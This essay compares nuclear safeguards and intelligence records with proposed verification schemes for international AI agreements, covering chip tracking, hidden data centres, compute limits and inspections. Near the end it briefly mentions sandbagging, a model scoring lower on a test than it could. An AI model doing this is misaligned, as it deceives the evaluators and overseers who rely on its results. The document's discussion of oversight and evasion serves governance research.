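Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and carried out 139 inspections at 106 sites in two months. Other governments had suspected nuclear work at eight of these sites, but the inspectors found no sign of it. At most of the former research and manufacturing sites they checked for changes since 1998, the equipment had decayed so badly that Iraq would have needed to renovate the sites before restarting work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not yet clear Iraq, because these checks were still under way. In March 2003 it told the UN Security Council that Iraq's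 aluminum tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries.

The invasion began on 20 March 2003. American-led search teams later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

Governments had some reason to doubt a clean report in 2003, because Iraq had fooled inspectors before. But in the 1980s the inspectors saw only a small part of one site, while in 2003 they could go anywhere and follow up specific tips, so their failure to find anything in 2003 was much stronger evidence.

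### How often intelligence has been wrong

Researchers disagree about whether Iraq in 2003 was typical. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American estimates of 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to build nuclear weapons. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study they published in 2014, finds that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. It attributes the errors mostly to the influence of existing policy. In *Weapons grade*, Geoff Koch reports that the United States overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

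Bollfrass found almost the reverse. By his count, American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while agencies in continental Europe were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and he regards Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

Nicholas Miller (2021) studied how well American analysts judged which states intended to get the bomb. Of 199 testable judgements from 1957 to 1966, close to 80% were correct. The study's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows accuracy rising from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960, mainly because analysts less often predicted bombs that were never built. Miller attributes the improvement to analysts learning from their early mistakes. Better satellites are a less likely cause, because early satellites were not aimed at the countries where the estimates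 improved most, such as West Germany and Japan.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Montgomery and Mount looked only at countries under suspicion. More than half of the judgements in Miller's sample were that a state would not seek the bomb, which was usually a safe prediction.

Montgomery and Bollfrass disagree about the direction of the errors because they judge individual programmes differently. In 2010 Montgomery described the American warnings about North Korean enrichment as dubious. North Korea revealed an enrichment plant later that year, which counts against his judgement. Judging a few programmes differently would noticeably change a count of nine in 16.

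### How often hidden programmes succeed

MIT political scientist Vipin Narang sorted nuclear programmes by how states pursued them. He counted at least 29 states that made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 that tried to build them and 10 that succeeded (MIT News). Ten of the 19 worked in secret without a powerful protector, and of those, only South Africa got the bomb, according to Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*.

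The other nine succeeded. Six, including the United States, China and India, were strong enough to proceed with little fear of being stopped. The remaining three were Israel and Pakistan, which the United States tolerated, and North Korea, which China shielded. On these figures, protection from a major power helped far more than secrecy, which fits the cases of Pakistan and North Korea, where early alarms did not stop the programs.

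The perfect record of the protected states is less impressive than it looks, because the main evidence of a major power's protection is that the power did not stop the programme. Switzer also considers Narang's theory a rule of thumb rather than a statistically testable model. The sample of ten hidden programmes is very small, and even if each had a one-in-three chance of success, there would be about a 10% chance that no more than one succeeded.

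### Whether most states wanted the bomb

Lack of interest may explain the small number of nuclear-armed states better than the layers do. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear weapons capability by the 1970s. His defence secretary had just given him a list of eight that might have the bomb by 1973. Of those eight, only China and Israel had it by then. India and South Africa built it later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never did. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* finds that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War were too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts.

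Robichaud thinks the forecasters went wrong by assuming that any state able to build a bomb would do so. In his view, most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. The cases of Sweden and Switzerland are consistent with this. Both pursued a bomb until the late 1960s, and Narang concludes that they held back because they were divided about whether it would make them safer, not because of technical trouble or foreign interference.

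Knox and Squassoni (2021) report the more common view, that the NPT played the pivotal role. Supporters of this view can point out that a government's interest in a bomb depends partly on what its neighbours are doing, and that inspections offer some reassurance about them. The threat of sanctions discourages governments from building a bomb, and an alliance with a nuclear-armed state reduces their need for one. A decision not to build a bomb may therefore owe something to the treaty even when it looks like a free choice. Taiwan and Libya certainly had programmes, and gave them up under pressure.

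Lack of demand still better explains why most countries have no nuclear weapons. If about 29 states ever made an effort to get them, more than 160 did not, and inspectors can hardly have stopped states that never tried. Restraint was also common before 1970, when most of the layers did not exist. The controls probably mattered most for the few governments that were tempted, by adding years of delay and a high risk of exposure.

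### What the record leaves out

The table includes only breaches that came to light, so it cannot show what share of breaches the regime detects. If another state has built a bomb and kept it secret, Narang's figure of one success in ten is too low. The median delays may also be too short, because they don't include a breach that is still hidden after 30 years.

The cases also leave out deterred attempts, which makes the layers look less effective than they are. A government that considered a secret plant, learned that traces on a cotton cloth could expose it and dropped the idea would probably leave no public record. Shaw (2022) makes a related criticism in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, arguing that because Narang's cases include only states that seriously considered the bomb, they cannot explain why most states never did.

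Suppose 100 governments think about cheating. The risk of discovery deters 80 of them, and other states eventually catch 15 of the 20 that cheat. Historians would have 15 breaches to study, the same number as if only 20 governments had ever been tempted and the risk had deterred none of them.

A change of government occasionally allows a partial check. South Africa revealed its six bombs in 1993, as white minority rule was ending. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania's communist government had secretly separated plutonium, and in 2026 Syria's new rulers disclosed the old government's uranium store. American agencies had already suspected South Africa, and Israel and the United States were already watching the Syrian store, which suggests that large programmes seldom go entirely unnoticed. But governments that stay in power rarely disclose secret nuclear work, so the states with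 the most to hide may never face such a check.

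## What AI regimes can and cannot take from these cases

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named the IAEA as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, according to the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. OpenAI builds frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Training one takes an enormous number of calculations, known as compute, on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with suitable chips can run. Researchers who want international limits on training or releasing such models have looked to nuclear safeguards for ways to check compliance.

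### What researchers have borrowed

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that inspections focused on declared plants repeatedly missed secret ones, and that every strong inspection system grew out of a weaker one. He advised governments to start with a limited system for AI whose powers they could extend quickly. He also found no known major failure of the strongest nuclear systems, including safeguards with an Additional Protocol, but this evidence is limited because Iran and Syria never brought the Protocol into force.

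Some later proposals give inspectors too much credit. Exiles or foreign intelligence gave the first warning of Iran's undeclared enrichment plants, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says the IAEA's monitoring uncovered them. An AI agency based on that account would rely too heavily on its own inspectors.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess states and asked how feasible an AI version of each would be. She discusses three in detail:

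| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source monitoring | Public database of news, research papers and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about their models' tests and incidents | Medium | Companies already publish some of this, but choose what to include |
| Physical inventory | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | No international body can demand it |

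These ratings measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, not how much it would catch. The hardware inventory, rated lowest, corresponds to material accounting, on which the rest of nuclear safeguards depends. A public database would address a smaller failure, like the IAEA's in the 1980s, when nobody there was reading the published signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges. Krawec also recommends checking open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside measurements against each other, as the IAEA does.

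*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which agreements states could verify. It assumes that developers can split training among many small data centres, that algorithms improve fast, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. Even so, it finds that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious work. Even then, the report expects only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons move around and armies will not let rivals inspect them.

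*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from a research event run by Uppsala University in April 2026, draws on data from 33 past treaties. In two-party agreements, the parties nearly always inspect each other, while agreements among many states use an institution's inspectors about half the time. Institutions also rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. The paper therefore suggests a new agency that continuously monitors chips and power and sends inspectors automatically when it detects an anomaly, because states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector. An automatic trigger could have led to a demand for an inspection in Syria, where the IAEA never used its right to a special inspection, but it could not have forced Syria to let inspectors in.

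*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. Three American-Soviet or American-Russian treaties scored highest, led by START I at 59, followed by the 2015 Iran deal at 49. The ban on biological weapons scored 19. The paper concludes that political conditions explain the differences better than the danger of the weapon does. The scores cover what a treaty provides for, not how long it lasts. Inspectors in Iran, for example, lost most of their extra access within about five years.

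### Chips as the thing to count

Most proposals start with chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI chips are fairly specialised and fill large buildings, while data and algorithms take up almost no space and electricity has countless other uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips, like nuclear material, come from a few producers, but unlike nuclear material, they do not emit radiation that border guards can detect.

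Chips should be easier to account for than the plutonium powder at Tokai, because inspectors can count them individually. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The country could still show inspectors fakes, so each chip needs an identity that is hard to copy.

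Sampling cannot reveal chips that nobody registered. Russian plants had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they could not say how much uranium they had started with. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 data centres with 10,000 each. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have states gather their chips into monitored sites, with international checks on the process. The longer governments wait to start a register, the more chips they will have to trace.

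### Export controls on chips and tools

In the Libya case, one workshop in a country without controls could make centrifuge parts, and Kemp found that small teams in many countries could build a simple centrifuge. Advanced chips are harder to obtain this way, and nobody can currently build a secret factory for them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could stop production if tracking failed.

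Finished chips are easier to divert than the machines that make them. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite US export controls. A trader could buy servers for an ordinary business in a country with weak controls and then resell them, much as Khan's associates relabelled centrifuge parts in Dubai. Export rules that apply only to the first buyer would not cover the resale, so the register has to track each chip to where it is used.

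A customer can also rent chips over the internet without moving them across a border. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that cloud companies check who their customers are. Like the "know" test in catch-all controls, this check can fail if the customer lies, as Tahir did when he told his Malaysian supplier that the centrifuge parts were for the oil industry.

### Weights and methods

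Model weights, like the centrifuge designs Khan took, can be copied without anything going missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable one-terabyte drive. Stolen weights are also useful sooner than stolen centrifuge drawings, because a thief with enough chips can run the model immediately.

One proposed defence is to encrypt a model so that only approved chips can decrypt it. Baker and colleagues mention this as a possible way to track every use of a frontier model, but current chips' security features are not strong enough to rely on against a capable state. A developer could also adopt the two-person rule from nuclear weapons work, so that no employee could copy the model's weights alone.

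None of this helps once a developer publishes a model's weights, as many companies do, because no government can recall the copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The nuclear regime offers little guidance on open weights, because its members never had to decide whether a company could give away finished bomb material. Research methods also spread through papers and staff who change jobs.

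### Staff and outside evaluators

Frits Veerman lost his job after warning his employer about Khan. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff at AI developers report directly to inspectors. Inspectors would meet privately with every employee for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Staff could describe a suspected violation but not hand over code or weights, and inspectors would pay rewards only for claims they could confirm.

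Large projects give such a scheme many possible witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. But AI systems are taking over part of the engineering, which could leave fewer people who know what a project is doing. A government could also pick a small, loyal team, as it would for a secret weapons plant.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why staff need to know in advance what they may disclose. The Associated Press reported that on 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the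 problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts do not establish who is right. A company has good reason to protect secrets, but can also use a secrecy rule against staff whose warnings it dislikes. Veerman waited 42 years for an official finding in his favour. If an agreement listed what staff may tell an evaluator, investigators could judge a dismissal against that list rather than against the company's policy.

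### Finding an undeclared data centre

Suppose Arland, the imaginary state with the hidden enrichment plant, joins a treaty that limits AI training. It keeps back 10,000 chips, each as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and installs them in an unmarked building. Like Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, the building is undeclared, so routine inspections don't cover it.

A data centre whose chips draw about 10 megawatts would be hard to hide. That is roughly 100 times the power of the small centrifuge plant that Marvin Miller described. The chips would fit in about 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling towers, which only 3% of smaller American commercial buildings have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test on satellite images in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

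Arland could therefore split the chips among ten buildings, each with 1,000 chips and cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel. The equipment for 100 chips would fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Splitting the work slows training, but Harack and colleagues assume that the slowdown will become small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 chips, and that a state trying to hide its chips could conceal more than that. Inspectors would then depend on purchase records, informants and national intelligence, as they did in Iraq and Syria.

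Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that record traffic between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They call the layers largely independent and say each could in principle detect any large violation. But the first three can monitor only chips that carry the right features or sit beside the right devices. If Arland's hidden chips are old ones with neither, all three layers will miss them. Baker and colleagues propose tracing the ownership of existing chips to cover this gap, and acknowledge that it will be difficult.

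### Inspecting a declared data centre

At a declared site, inspectors would have to establish what the chips are computing. At Fordow, a few particles of dust revealed enrichment to 83.7%, but computation leaves no similar residue to sample. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no equivalent of isotopes that inspectors can measure.

One proposed substitute is to rerun part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on chips they trust, and check that they get the same result. They then use power sensors to check whether the declared work accounts for everything the data centre did.

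Measurement error matters in AI regimes as it did at Rokkasho. If inspectors can estimate the total computing of a 100,000-chip site to within 5%, the operator could divert the work of 5,000 chips without exceeding the error. In two months, those chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations, the most that one proposed treaty would allow for any model.

Inspectors also have to protect secrets. The United States rejected a verification scheme for the biological weapons ban partly to protect companies' proprietary information, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters for this reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military bases. This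 would make it harder for a state to refuse inspectors entry by claiming that a site is military, as North Korea did. Harack and colleagues suggest using a data centre that both sides have checked, where inspectors could test a model but not copy it.

### No agreed significant quantity

The IAEA can plan inspections because its members accept 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity" and agree roughly on how fast a state could turn it into a bomb. There is no such agreement for AI. The draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two other proposals set it at 10²⁷. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, whereas critics of the IAEA's significant quantities wanted to cut them to about an eighth.

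The choice of limit determines how quickly inspectors would have to act. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in a long training run might achieve 40% of that. The time needed to reach each limit would then be:

| Limit (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
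| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would hardly matter, and satellites can find most sites that could exceed the limit in a year. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to find sites of 1,000 chips within a month.

These times resemble a breakout estimate more than a conversion time, because they measure work rather than danger. Nobody can say with confidence what a model trained with 10²⁵ operations will be able to do. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics that does not change, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If that requirement halved every year, a job that now needs 10,000 chips would need 1,250 after three years, a cluster well below the size that satellites can reliably find.

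A state could also start from a published model and train it further, much as Iran could start from uranium already enriched to 60%. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for this further training, a tenth of its limit for training a model from scratch.

### Whether an "IAEA for AI" could work

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is useful across the whole economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. They also argue that AI has no input like plutonium that a group of suppliers can withhold, since chips get past controls, rivals will learn to make them and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Their third argument is that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the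 value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They would rather build on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Their argument about inputs is convincing for models that are already public or cheap to train. It is weaker for the next frontier model, which still needs thousands of chips from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that concentration to last for some years. Standards bodies also have little experience with governments that sign the rules and then hide a breach, which is the problem safeguards exist to solve.

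The line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology is less clear than critics of the comparison with AI often claim. A 2024 piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists holds that the line is hard and that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but Japan built Tokai and Rokkasho to recover plutonium for power stations. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that states settled it by negotiation. India's "peaceful" explosion led to one such dispute. Once governments had agreed on a line, however, inspectors could measure whether uranium was above 20%. The same AI chips can train a medical model one week and a tool for cyberattacks the next, and inspectors could not tell the two uses apart from the outside.

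Private ownership makes inspection harder in another way. Nuclear inspectors mostly deal with governments, while companies own the leading AI models and the chips that run them. Those companies also compete for the people an inspectorate would need. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an inspector's pay at the IAEA or its chemical weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer on frontier AI. They also expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme to agree on the Additional Protocol.

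Krawec, citing Horowitz and Kahn among others, notes that critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable. She replies that individual tools may transfer even if the institution does not. This is true of open-source monitoring and random checks on chips, which don't require an institution like the IAEA, but compulsory inventories and inspections need some authority to order them. For American companies, the US government could be that authority long before any international agency exists.

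### Proposals at the end of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress: SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Under these bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The White House has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is more independent than India was when it inspected its own reactor, but still has a reason to keep the developer happy.

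Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also proposes that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

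A state could finish its bomb parts before nuclear inspectors noticed any missing metal, a problem they have never solved. A waiting period would spare AI evaluators this problem, because Amodei's rule would require the developer to stop while they did their work. The wait would help only if evaluators could finish useful tests in that time and someone could extend it when the results were bad. A model may also score lower on a test than it could. Researchers call this sandbagging, and inspectors testing a uranium sample face no equivalent problem.

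International talks on AI are at an earlier stage. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for AI risks backed by independent oversight. Röhrlich notes that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. A framework agreed in one year would probably have to leave inspections for later. That would fit Baker's advice only if the framework also gave someone the power to add them.

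In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that in a written statement. Talks between these two governments are a promising place to start, because agreements between two rivals had the strongest verification in Wan and colleagues' ranking. But Harack and colleagues expect verification to be hardest for military AI, and a rule about large data centres would be much easier to check.
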